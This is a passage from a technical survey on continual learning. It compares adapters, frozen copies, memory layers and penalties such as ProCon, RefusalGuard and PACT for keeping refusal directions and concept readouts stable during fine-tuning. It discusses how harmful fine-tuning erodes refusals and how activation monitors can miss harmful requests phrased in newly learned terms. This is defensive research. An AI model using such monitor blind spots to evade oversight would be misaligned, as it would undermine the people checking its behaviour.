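Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, instead project the gradient in the geometry defined by the Fisher matrix. Their method beat OGD by a significant margin on four of five image benchmarks but did poorly on shuffled digits, and it took 40–80% more training time. However, their printed formula is not a true projection. With one weight and one stored gradient, a true projection would permit no update, but if the Fisher information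 is 1 on the old data and 2 on the new, the formula reverses the new gradient. The accuracy gains may be real, but they are not evidence that the updates leave the protected outputs unchanged.

For a fixed readout, the requirement is the same in any geometry: the update must be perpendicular to the plain gradients ∇c(x). The Fisher matrix $F$ can only help choose among the updates that meet it. If the columns of $V$ are those plain gradients, the natural-gradient step that preserves the readings to first order is

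$$\delta=-\eta\left[F^{-1}g-F^{-1}V\big(V^{\top}F^{-1}V\big)^{-1}V^{\top}F^{-1}g\right].$$

Multiplying by $V^{\top}$ gives zero, as it should. The same formula works for Adam if $F^{-1}$ stands for Adam's per-weight scaling.

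## Freezing the base model and training small added modules

Penalties and projections let training change the weights that compute a representation, so they protect it only on inputs the probe set covers. Another approach freezes the original weights and trains new ones added to the network. The original computation then remains available for every input, including those outside the probe set.

### From progressive networks to LoRA

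Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, did this for networks that play games. After a network (a "column") has learned one task, they freeze it and place a new column with random weights beside it. Each layer of the new column receives the previous layer's activations from both columns:

$$h_i^{(2)}=f\big(W_i\,h_{i-1}^{(2)}+U_i\,h_{i-1}^{(1)}\big),$$

where $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$ are the activations of the old and new columns, and $W_i$ and $U_i$ are trainable. No connection runs back into the old column, which meets Aguilar's condition that no trainable weight feeds the frozen part. The old column cannot forget anything, and the new one can still use its features.

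The table shows average scores over the whole of training on a new game, as a percentage of what a single new network scored.

| Network | Pong variants | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network, only output layer retrained | 35% | 41% | 88% |
| Old network, all layers retrained | 181% | 133% | 235% |
| New column beside a frozen random one | 134% | 96% | 185% |
| New column beside the frozen old one | 209% | 132% | 491% |

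Retraining only the output layer mostly failed, so the frozen features were not enough by themselves. With a second column, the network learned about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. A few outliers account for the 491%, and the medians on the mazes were 115% and 112%. But every task adds a column, and someone has to specify which column to use.

Adapters are much smaller additions. Early versions, from 2017 and 2019, were trainable layers inserted between frozen ones, which made the network deeper and therefore slower. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured the delay in GPT-2 medium, an early language model. Processing one sequence of 128 tokens took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the adapter design.

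Their own method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, avoids this delay by adding the new weights alongside an existing matrix. If a frozen matrix $W$ multiplies the input $x$, the adapted layer computes

$$(W+BA)\,x=Wx+B(Ax),$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. (In practice a constant multiplies $BA$.) A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has 16,777,216 weights. With $r=16$, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 weights each, and their total of 131,072 is 0.8% of the original number. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing. After training, one can add $BA$ into $W$ and run the model at its original speed.

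### With the adapter off and on

Since training never changes $W$, switching the adapter off restores the base model's activations exactly on every input. If someone has merged the adapter into the model, subtracting $BA$ recovers $W$ only up to rounding error. Keeping the adapter separate or storing a copy of $W$ avoids this error.

With the adapter on, every activation after the first adapted matrix can move. Suppose the rank is 1, so that $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$. The matrix's output on $x$ then moves by $b\,(a\cdot x)$, and a readout of that output with the vector $v$ moves by

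$$(v\cdot b)(a\cdot x).$$

This is zero only if $b$ is at right angles to $v$ or $a$ is at right angles to $x$. Ordinary training ensures neither, though some methods for protecting refusals, described in the next section, add such a constraint. The rank limits how many directions the output can move in, but not how far it can move, so even a rank-one change can ruin a reading.

When a low-rank change alters one layer's output, later layers receive changed inputs and can shift further. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analyzes this in a simplified model of attention. The results suggest two thresholds beyond which the model forgets, one in the size of the low-rank change and one in the number of layers.

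### Where to put the adapters

Suppose again that a monitor reads a concept after layer 20 of a 32-layer model. One can put adapters only in the layers after layer 20, or in all 32 layers. With adapters in all 32, one can also run a frozen copy of the first 20 layers alongside the model, just to supply the readout.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts the multiplications used in training. For a matrix with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, computing the output, passing the error back to the layer below, and computing the matrix's gradient each take $N^2$ multiplications. LoRA replaces the gradient calculation with a much smaller one, so it needs about two-thirds of the computation of full training. Layers below the lowest adapter only need to compute their outputs. With adapters in the top 12 of 32 layers, the total is (20 + 2 × 12)/(3 × 32), or about 46% of full training.

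| Arrangement | Concept reading | Training computation compared with full training | Extra computation when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters in layers 21–32 | Same on every input | 46% | None |
| Adapters in all layers | Can change | 67% | None |
| Adapters in all layers, plus a frozen copy of layers 1–20 | Same on every input | 67% | 63% |

These figures exclude the small amount of computation the adapters add and the part of attention that compares tokens. Training time can also fall by less than computation does. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* that LoRA took about as long as full training and mainly saved memory.

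Putting adapters only above layer 20 leaves that layer and those below it frozen, which can limit new learning, as the robot policies with a frozen backbone suggest. Kermiche (2026), in *Modular Continual Learning via Zero-Leakage Reconstruction Routing and Autonomous Task Discovery*, deliberately accepts this limit. In his design, small networks read a middle layer to recognize which task an input belongs to. He freezes the layers below that point so that these readings never drift, and each task's adapters branch off above it.

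Adapters in all layers have the best chance of matching full training, but they don't protect the readout while they are on.

Keeping a frozen copy doesn't reduce the adapted model's capability, because it doesn't restrict how that model can change. It would work just as well beside a fully retrained model, but that would require storing the old weights of the first 20 layers too. With an unmerged LoRA adapter, the frozen and adapted calculations use the same stored $W$. Thinking Machines Lab notes that serving software can already run several adapters on one base model in the same batch. The base model without an adapter could be one more entry in that batch.

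### How a frozen copy goes out of date

In the two-weight unit, let the frozen weights (1,1) be the base model and add a vector (2,0) that only the new task uses. The new task's value is then

$$(1,1)\cdot x+(2,0)\cdot x .$$

This equals 1 + 2 = 3 on q = (1,0), as required. The concept readout stays attached to the base, so it still gives 2 on p = (1,1) and 1 on (0,1), where projection changed the reading to −1.

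But the protected copy, though unchanged, no longer matches the values the rest of the system uses. On q, the base gives 1 while the rest of the system uses 3. If the new task receives p, the system will use 4 where the readout shows 2.

How much this matters depends on what the readout is for. The base model can detect whether a prompt asks for help with a crime as well as it ever could, because that depends only on the prompt. A frozen copy is therefore a reasonable choice for that kind of monitor, at least until the adapted model learns to understand something that the base cannot. The base unit gives the same output for (1,0) and (0,1), but the adapted unit gives 3 and 1, so it can act on a distinction that is absent from the base unit's output. Similarly, a language model might learn a slang term or a code during later training, and a monitor that reads the frozen copy could miss a harmful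 request written that way.

A frozen copy is much less useful for detecting what the system itself believes or intends, because these depend on the adapted activations. It also doesn't support a safety behavior unless something acts on the copy's activations. One could feed them into the adapted model, as progressive networks do, but training can reduce the weights on those connections to zero. Rusu and colleagues write that the columns added for new tasks are free to "reuse, modify or ignore" the old features.

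One check that takes little compute is to apply the same readout to the base and adapted models and compare the results. In the two-weight unit, the gap is 2x₁, which is 2 on both p and q. A large gap suggests that the readout no longer has the same meaning in the adapted model. A small gap is weaker evidence that the meaning is unchanged, since the later layers might have stopped using the concept.

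### How much an adapter can learn

If adapters could not learn much, a model that had to become far more capable would eventually need full training, which would change its original weights. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence for this worry in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical text, and separately on smaller sets of questions and answers. On the large code dataset, LoRA's best result was 22.4% of test programs correct, roughly what full training had reached after 4 billion tokens.

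Newer studies are more favorable to LoRA. Öncel and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 6 billion tokens of web pages collected after the model's knowledge cutoff, then asked it about recent news. *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) used one 300-page history book. The scores in the table come from different tests, so they can be compared only within each row.

| Study | New material | LoRA | Full training |
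|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | 20 billion tokens of code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Biderman and colleagues | Up to 20 billion tokens of mathematical text | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Biderman and colleagues | 73 million tokens of coding questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Öncel and colleagues | 6 billion tokens of recent web pages | 0.534 | 0.540 |
| *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* | A history book | 29.4% | 30.4% |

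All the LoRA results in the table from Biderman and colleagues and from Öncel and colleagues used a high rank of 256. With rank 16, LoRA scored only 35.8% on the coding questions after four passes through the data. MiCA, a variant of LoRA, reached 39.2% on the history book with about half as many trainable weights, so better adapters may be possible.

Most of these results fit Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that a LoRA adapter covering all the layers keeps up with full training until it runs out of capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured that capacity by training adapters to memorize random tokens, which a model can only predict by storing them. In a model with 2.2 million weights, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with 3.95 for full training. At the same rate, the roughly 44 million weights in a rank-16 adapter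 for Llama-3.1-8B would hold 11 to 19 megabytes.

Thinking Machines Lab estimates that text contains at most about one bit of new information per token for a language model, so 20 billion tokens could contain up to 2.5 gigabytes. Even a rank-256 adapter for Llama-2-7B could store only about a tenth of that. The coding questions contain at most 9 megabytes, which would easily fit in the adapter.

The 6 billion tokens of web pages would not fit either, yet LoRA did well on them. Much of that material was probably familiar to the model, since only 30–40% of the pages had addresses that were new to the web crawl. Full training also improved the score only slightly from its starting value of 0.484. Rank 256 achieved about nine-tenths of that improvement and rank 128 about three-quarters. Repeating the full training run changed its score by 0.015, as much as the gap between rank 128 and full training.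 These results suggest that adapters are good enough for periodic updates, but they don't show whether adapters can absorb a large body of unfamiliar knowledge.

Capacity also depends on where the adapter is. In Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, Tan and colleagues found that adapters on the feed-forward layers stored 2.27 bits per weight, while adapters of about the same size on the attention layers stored 0.53. This agrees with the earlier result that attention weights learned few new facts. Adapters may also leave some of their capacity unused. Sawada and Goyal (2026) found in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* that LoRA's weight changes are concentrated in far fewer directions than the rank allows.

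Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, needs much less capacity. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit, right or wrong, the total is 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, and rank 1 matched full training, as this comparison predicts. An adapter with less than a thousandth as many weights as the model can therefore make the model much better at reasoning, so a small adapter doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior or internal representations have changed only a little.

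### How much adapters forget

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and general science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the LoRA model scored 61.7% and the fully trained one 54.5%. After the mathematical text, where LoRA had learned much less, the scores were almost equal, at 61.6% and 61.3%.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA can forget less than full training even when it learns the new task equally well. But they also found that LoRA often causes a kind of damage that full training rarely does, by adding strong new singular vectors that resemble none of the originals. They call these intruder dimensions. Singular vectors are the perpendicular directions into which any weight matrix can be broken down, each with a number for how strongly the matrix acts along it. Full training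 slightly adjusts the strong directions that already exist.

One experiment tested whether these directions cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on math problems, reducing that direction to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

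The damage accumulates if each adapter is merged into the model before the next one trains. Shuttleworth and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in a row. The model lost earlier abilities faster with LoRA, at every rank, than with full training. They trained a new output layer for each task before testing it, so a mismatch with an old readout can't explain the whole loss, and refitting a monitor may not fully restore its accuracy. Merged adapters also can't be switched off unless someone has kept the original weights.

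*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyzes a simplified network in which LoRA preserved more of the old representation than full training only if the network's units had not yet specialized in the first task. After they specialized, LoRA reused them and forgot as much as full training did. If a monitor can read a concept reliably, the units have presumably already specialized, so LoRA may not protect that concept. However, the theory covers a far simpler network than a language model.

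No choice of LoRA rank seems to avoid the trade-off between learning and forgetting. Öncel and colleagues compared 191 pairs of learning and forgetting rates across models, learning rates, datasets and ranks. Models lost about 0.6 previously correct answers for each new question they learned to answer. Average scores hid these losses because the gains usually outnumbered them. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies an EWC-like penalty to the adapter and recovers about 4 points of the lost accuracy, but the model learns less or more slowly as the penalty increases.

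Shuttleworth and colleagues see their results as a reason to use many adapters without combining them. Each adapter then starts from the same base, and the damage it does not carry over to the others. But this requires a way to choose the right adapter, a problem that progressive networks also had. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, stored invented phone numbers in several small adapters. When the correct small adapter was always active, they outperformed one large adapter of the same total size. In another test, with one adapter per research paper, a standard text search chose the adapter. The search made enough mistakes that performance could be worse than with a single adapter for all the papers. A monitor that reads adapted activations would also need a separate check for each adapter.

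### Training a few memory slots

A memory layer adds a very large store of weights but uses only a few of them for each input, whereas LoRA adds a small change that affects every input. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a 22-layer model with 1.3 billion weights, in which a memory of a million slots replaces the feed-forward part of layer 12. Each token's activation serves as a query, and each of four lookups returns a weighted average of the 32 best-matching slots.

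Training on new facts changes only a few hundred slots at a time. To choose them, the method looks for slots that the new material uses a lot and that ordinary text rarely uses. The score for slot $i$ is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1},$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the new batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of stored batches of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is how many of those use the slot. Search engines use the same formula to find the words that distinguish a document.

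Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on unrelated questions. Performance on those questions fell by 89% with full training, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory training. Sparse memory training also learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. LoRA's large loss suggests that a stream of isolated facts is much harder for it than large, varied datasets.

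The same design could keep a designated representation exactly fixed on a set of probe inputs. Activations in layers 1 to 11 stay the same on every input because those layers are frozen. Above them, an input's activations stay exactly the same if none of its tokens uses a slot that has changed. Freezing every slot that the probe inputs use would therefore keep their activations fixed through the whole network. This would need a stricter rule than the scoring formula, which only makes such slots less likely to be chosen for training. It might also leave no slots for learning. Ten thousand probe tokens would make over a million slot lookups, and the number of slots left would depend on how often the tokens shared them.

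Lin and colleagues measured test scores rather than activations, and only on factual questions. They suggest trying larger models and skills such as coding next. The method also requires a model with a memory layer, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to pretrained models and again reports little forgetting.

### Growing a model on frozen layers

A model can also gain capability by getting deeper. *Growing Transformers* (Bochkov, 2025) trains a few layers, freezes them, then adds new layers on top and trains only those and the output layer. For any given input, every readout of the frozen layers stays exactly the same as the model grows.

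He compared this with ordinary training of all the layers together, using nine-layer models with the same fixed token encoding. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, was 4.12 for the grown model and 3.71 for the ordinary one. The grown model had 105.0 million trainable weights in its final stage, and the ordinary one had 180.5 million. Each result comes from a single run with shared settings, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the grown model's higher perplexity fits the other evidence that fixed lower layers limit what the upper ones can learn.

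In a longer run, Bochkov grew a model to 16 layers over 68.9 billion tokens. It scored 28.9% on a broad multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, so the run is hardly evidence about capable models. He notes that the early layers cannot be revised once frozen and that a long schedule can make the model increasingly rigid. He partly remedies this by training LoRA adapters in all the layers between stages of growth. The adapters also change the activations of the frozen layers, so the model regains some flexibility but loses the fixed readout.

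## Holding the refusal direction of chat models in place

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on harmless data can weaken the refusals. Training through an adapter does not prevent this, because the adapter can still change the activations that refusal depends on. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this weakening by protecting a single direction at each layer and leaving the rest of the activation free to change.

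### The refusal direction and its drift

To find the direction, they give a model a set of harmful instructions $H$ and a set of harmless ones $B$, and record each layer's activation $x^{(\ell)}$ at the last token. The refusal direction at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$r^{(\ell)}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{s\in H}x^{(\ell)}(s)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s\in B}x^{(\ell)}(s).$$

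The method comes from Arditi and colleagues, who also found that strengthening the direction in a model's activations can make the model refuse, and removing it can make the model comply. This shows that the network uses the direction in producing refusals.

Du and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction during ten epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary fine-tuning and measured its cosine similarity with the original. The direction drifted in all three models they tested, and it shifted most in the first epoch. They suggest this is because the high loss at the start of training causes large changes to the weights. The drift tended to grow with depth in the two Llama models. In Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers but also strong in the deep layers.

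Cosine similarity ignores length, so it would miss a shrinking gap between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues found such shrinkage in their 138 fine-tuned models when they measured how well the original refusal direction still separated the two kinds of request just before the answer. The direction kept a median of 43% of its separation in the models with weakened refusal and 88% in the others. A similar direction computed at the end of the request kept all of its separation in both groups.

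### The ProCon penalty

Du and colleagues call their method ProCon, for "projection constraint". Before training, they record the projection of each training example's activations onto the original refusal direction. They then penalize any change in it:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\big|\,r^{(\ell)}\cdot x_j^{(\ell)}-r^{(\ell)}\cdot x_{j,0}^{(\ell)}\,\big|\Big],$$

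where $x_j^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at the $j$-th token of the answer, $x_{j,0}^{(\ell)}$ is its value before training, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

This penalty depends on the reading, whereas EWC's depends on the weights. In the two-weight unit, applying it to the reading on p would allow the solution (3,−1), which satisfies both demands. But ProCon uses the new training examples as its probe inputs, which in the unit would be like holding the value on q at 1 while the new task requires 3. The conflict is milder in a language model, which has thousands of other directions available, but the penalty still applies to the same inputs on which the new task requires the model to change.

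The penalty also covers only the fine-tuning data, which are usually harmless, so it does not directly constrain activations on harmful requests. Those activations could lose their projection onto the refusal direction even if every training example kept its own. Du and colleagues therefore tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the training data, which extend the penalty to harmful requests and also train the model to respond safely.

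### How well it protects refusal

Du and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the attention weights of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen2 (7 billion). The training data was a mixture of 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues. They chose this mixture because many earlier defenses had done well on simple classification data but failed on harder material. They then tested the models on 500 reasoning problems and six sets of harmful requests, four of which used prompts designed to get around refusals.

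An attack counted as successful unless the answer contained a phrase from a list of harmless responses. Each table cell gives the average attack success rate, then accuracy on the reasoning problems.

| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
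| Safety examples only | 35.3% / 66.8% | – | – |
| Light constraint throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong constraint early | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Strong constraint early, plus safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

On Llama 2, the best version removed most of the damage without weakening the model's reasoning, but safety examples alone accounted for just over half of its improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint accounted for a larger share of the improvement on a second measure, in which GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 3.33, safety examples alone 2.51 and the early constraint alone 1.39. Adding safety examples to the early constraint did not improve the score (1.44).

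ProCon worked less well on Llama 3. Without safety examples, more than a third of attacks still succeeded, compared with 31.4% for another method, which shifts early learning onto less safety-sensitive parts of the model. With safety examples, the rates were close, at 9.2% for ProCon and 11.0% for the other method. Du and colleagues did not report results for Llama 3 or Qwen2 with safety examples alone, so it is unclear how much the constraint contributed to the final results on those models.

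ProCon also helped when the training data contained 100 deliberately harmful examples. The attack success rate on Llama 2 was 67.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.4% with safety examples alone, 39.8% with the early constraint alone and 15.2% with both. These tests don't cover harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, so some of the gain could have come from the model becoming more cautious in general.

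### Lifting the constraint

A strong constraint throughout training reduced attacks further than a light one, but the models learned the reasoning task less well. The best version therefore applies the strong constraint only during a warm-up and then switches to ordinary fine-tuning. The Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen, or half as many with safety examples. The warm-up does little for reasoning, so the models still need the full ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning afterward.

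After the warm-up, nothing holds the direction in place. The method relies on the direction drifting less after this early phase, and drift did slow over those ten epochs. Du and colleagues also tried keeping a very light constraint after the warm-up, which changed attack success by at most about three points, sometimes for the worse. But the later training used the same data as the warm-up. A new dataset could raise the loss again and restart the fast drift, so someone who fine-tunes a model repeatedly would probably need a new warm-up each time.

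A newer method keeps its penalty on throughout. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, freeze the model and train small modules that edit its activations at selected layers. They protect a subspace of several refusal directions, because some research suggests that one direction doesn't capture refusal fully. If $P$ projects onto that subspace and $\delta$ is the change that a module makes to an activation, the penalty is

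$$\lambda\,\lVert P\delta\rVert^2 .$$

This is a version of the adapter constraint mentioned earlier, which keeps an adapter's output directions at right angles to the readout vector.

After Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests was 70.5% with LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on grade-school math problems was also lower with RefusalGuard, at 67.0% compared with 76.0% with LoRA. The model would not have learned mathematics from ten harmful examples, so RefusalGuard seems to have damaged an ability the model already had. This may be because blocking the easiest direction forces larger edits elsewhere, as with the nearly overlapping inputs in the two-weight unit.

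RefusalGuard's penalty also compares activations only immediately before and after each edit. An edit in an early layer can therefore change what later layers add along the refusal directions without increasing the penalty at those layers. ProCon's penalty includes such changes because it compares activations with their values before training.

### Freezing safety-related layers

A simpler approach is to find the layers that matter most for safety and freeze them. Du and colleagues tested one such method, SPPFT, on Llama 2. Attack success was 47.4% and reasoning accuracy was 59.6%, both worse than with even the light version of ProCon. With 100 harmful examples in the data, attack success reached 76.2%, higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

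As with other frozen modules, the surrounding layers can still change, and training can't adapt the frozen weights to the new task.

ProCon's results also depended on the rest of the network. When Du and colleagues applied a light constraint only at the last layer of Llama 2, attack success was 48.3%, compared with 28.8% when they constrained every layer. Reasoning accuracy was about the same in both cases.

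### Protecting weights or output words instead

Other methods protect the weights or the model's outputs, and *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) constrains weights and activations together. AlignGuard-LoRA, which Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, introduced, works on the weights. It computes the Fisher information matrix $F$ and treats its most sensitive directions as critical to safety. It then splits the adapter's weight change into a part within those directions, $\Delta W_A$, and a remainder, $\Delta W_T$. The main penalty is

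$$\lambda_A\,\lVert F^{1/2}\,\Delta W_A\rVert_F^2 ,$$

and further terms limit the remainder and discourage overlap between the two parts.

In the main test, a version of Llama 3 refused 91.3% of unsafe prompts before it was fine-tuned on summarization. Afterward, it refused 71.4% when trained with ordinary LoRA and 92.3% when trained with AlignGuard-LoRA. Das and colleagues describe this as a 50% reduction in drift, but these figures would mean that the drift disappeared.

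The method's design is also questionable because Das and colleagues compute the Fisher matrix $F$ from the loss on the new task. This finds the weight directions that matter for summarizing, which may not be the ones that matter for refusing. They report that changes along the most sensitive directions reduce refusals, but such changes could disturb many behaviors, so this doesn't show that the directions are specific to safety. A better-targeted version would compute $F$ from the refusal readout on harmful requests, as in the concept-specific form of EWC.

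One of the overlap terms is the squared cosine between $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_T$. The two are orthogonal by construction, so the term as printed is always zero, yet Das and colleagues report that removing it makes drift worse. Either the code differs from the formula or the reported effect has another cause. Either way, the results are weak evidence for the method as described.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, which instead constrains the probabilities of 50 output tokens. The researchers compared a chat model with the version from before its safety training and chose the tokens whose probability rose most in responses to harmful questions. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "but". Boosting all 50 tokens in a model without safety training reduced the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens had almost no effect.

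During fine-tuning, PACT penalizes the difference between the new model's probabilities for these tokens and those of a frozen reference model. The reference probabilities are weighted toward the tokens most associated with safety, but the new model's are not. The penalty is therefore nonzero even for an unchanged model, and it pushes the model toward those tokens. This may be one reason some models ended up safer than they started. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 fell from 9.5% before fine-tuning to 0% after training with PACT on math problems mixed with harmful examples.

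In the main experiments, a tenth of the training data was harmful. When Qwen 2.5 was trained to classify news stories, attack success on the same set of requests was 95.0% after ordinary training and 13.5% with PACT, with similar accuracy on the news task. When all the training data were harmless, ordinary training raised attack success only from 7.0% to 8.0%. PACT brought it to 6.0% but lowered task accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. These results show that PACT resists harmful data, but they provide little evidence about the harmless fine-tuning that Du and colleagues studied.

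The name *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* also overstates the role of the 50 tokens. In the news test, penalizing changes to the whole vocabulary gave 73.0% attack success, and restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens gave 69.0%. Weighting those tokens by importance reduced it to 51.5%. Mixing in predictions that the reference model made from the answer so far, without the user's request, gave the largest improvement, to 10.5%. Wang and colleagues argue that without this step, a harmful training example weakens the reference model's own tendency to refuse.

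PACT could preserve refusals even if the refusal direction rotated, provided the output probabilities stayed the same. But a monitor that still used the old direction would become less reliable.

### Is a stable direction the cause of stable refusal?

Du and colleagues argue that drift in the refusal direction is one of the main causes of weakened refusal. Their evidence is that ProCon reduces both. But ProCon affects the whole course of training, so it might protect refusal by limiting changes to the network in general. Du and colleagues don't report an obvious control, which would be to apply the same penalty to a random direction or to the direction for an unrelated property. If refusals survived equally well, the protection would not depend on the refusal direction in particular.

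*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) has a similar limitation, because a single intervention changed both the direction's rotation and the model's refusals. The paper presents a defense for models that write code. During harmful fine-tuning, this defense reduced the rotation of a harmfulness direction from 54.4° to 20.4° and restored most of the lost probability of starting an answer with a refusal.

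Cao and colleagues provide more detailed evidence, though it is also correlational. Across their 138 models, higher harmful compliance went with less separation between harmful and harmless requests on the original harmfulness probe just before the answer (rank correlation −0.87). The same pattern held for individual requests. On a scale from 0 for the average harmless request to 1 for the original model's average harmful one, the median was 0.39 for requests that a model complied with and 0.62 for those it refused. The original model's scores hardly predicted which requests models would comply with.

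The timing also fits a causal explanation. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the probe's separation had already fallen to a median of 0.50 of its original value after 25 of the 200 training steps, and it finished at 0.45. Most of the internal change therefore came before most of the rise in harmful compliance, which had reached only 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points by step 25. Some of the internal change was not specific to refusal, since a probe for request length at that position also kept less of its separation in models with weakened refusal (0.58) than in the others (0.72).

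The closest thing to a direct test comes from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They take the refusal direction $r$ from the original model and write it into a weight matrix $W$ of the fine-tuned one:

$$W'=W+\alpha\,r\,r^{\top}\Pi W,$$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the output directions that are most active on harmful prompts. The change amplifies the refusal signal that the matrix still produces on such prompts, and should do little on harmless ones.

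In a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned on financial data, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests about finance from 71.8% to 7.0%. Refusals of harmless instructions rose by 1.3 points, the largest increase in any model tested. In a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on finance, the success rate fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%.

The original direction still worked after fine-tuning, and in one comparison it worked better than a direction recomputed from the fine-tuned model. A strong automated attack on a medical version of Llama 2 succeeded 31% of the time. Writing the recomputed direction into one layer reduced this to 25%, while writing the original direction into the same layer reduced it to 4%. Chhabra and colleagues also found that the edited layer's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller than before fine-tuning. Almost all of that drop came from changes in the inputs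 from earlier layers rather than in the layer's own weights, which supports ProCon's choice to constrain every layer.

But restoring refusal in this way doesn't prove that the weaker signal caused the loss. Adding enough of the same direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so it might restore refusals that had weakened for some other reason.

A better test would swap only the projection onto the refusal direction between the original and fine-tuned models, using a request that the original model refuses and the fine-tuned one answers. The first swap would set the projection at every layer of the fine-tuned model to its value in the original model on the same request, to see whether the refusal returns. The second would give the original model the fine-tuned model's projections, to see whether it stops refusing. If both happen, and swaps along random directions do nothing, then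 the change in projection explains the lost refusal. If the original model keeps refusing, something else must have changed too, such as how later layers respond to the direction.

Keeping the refusal direction stable would not guarantee that a model keeps refusing during later training, because the later layers could stop using that direction. Du and colleagues describe earlier work in which removing a small set of weights greatly weakened a model's refusals, but freezing those weights during fine-tuning did not preserve the refusals.

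## Anchoring whole representations and selected concepts

ProCon holds one number steady at each layer and leaves the rest of the activation free. An anchor penalty, a loss term that grows as chosen activations move away from their recorded values, can also hold a layer's whole output steady. That would protect every readout of the layer, including any built later, but it restricts far more of what the network computes.

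### Stable answers from drifting activations

Si and Qin trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on 20 tasks in a row, each with five classes of images. After every task, they ran the same images from the first task through the network and compared the activations with earlier ones. They repeated each experiment with ten networks.

They also removed batch normalization, a common component that rescales activations using running averages from the training data. Those averages shift when the pictures change, so they can alter a representation even if the weights stay fixed. Protecting a readout by freezing weights therefore requires freezing these averages too.

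The comparison covered plain training, EWC, replay with 300 stored images per class, and learning without forgetting (LwF). LwF protects the network's outputs and needs no old data. Before each new task, it copies the network and records the scores that the copy gives to the old classes on the new task's images. Training then penalizes changes in those scores:

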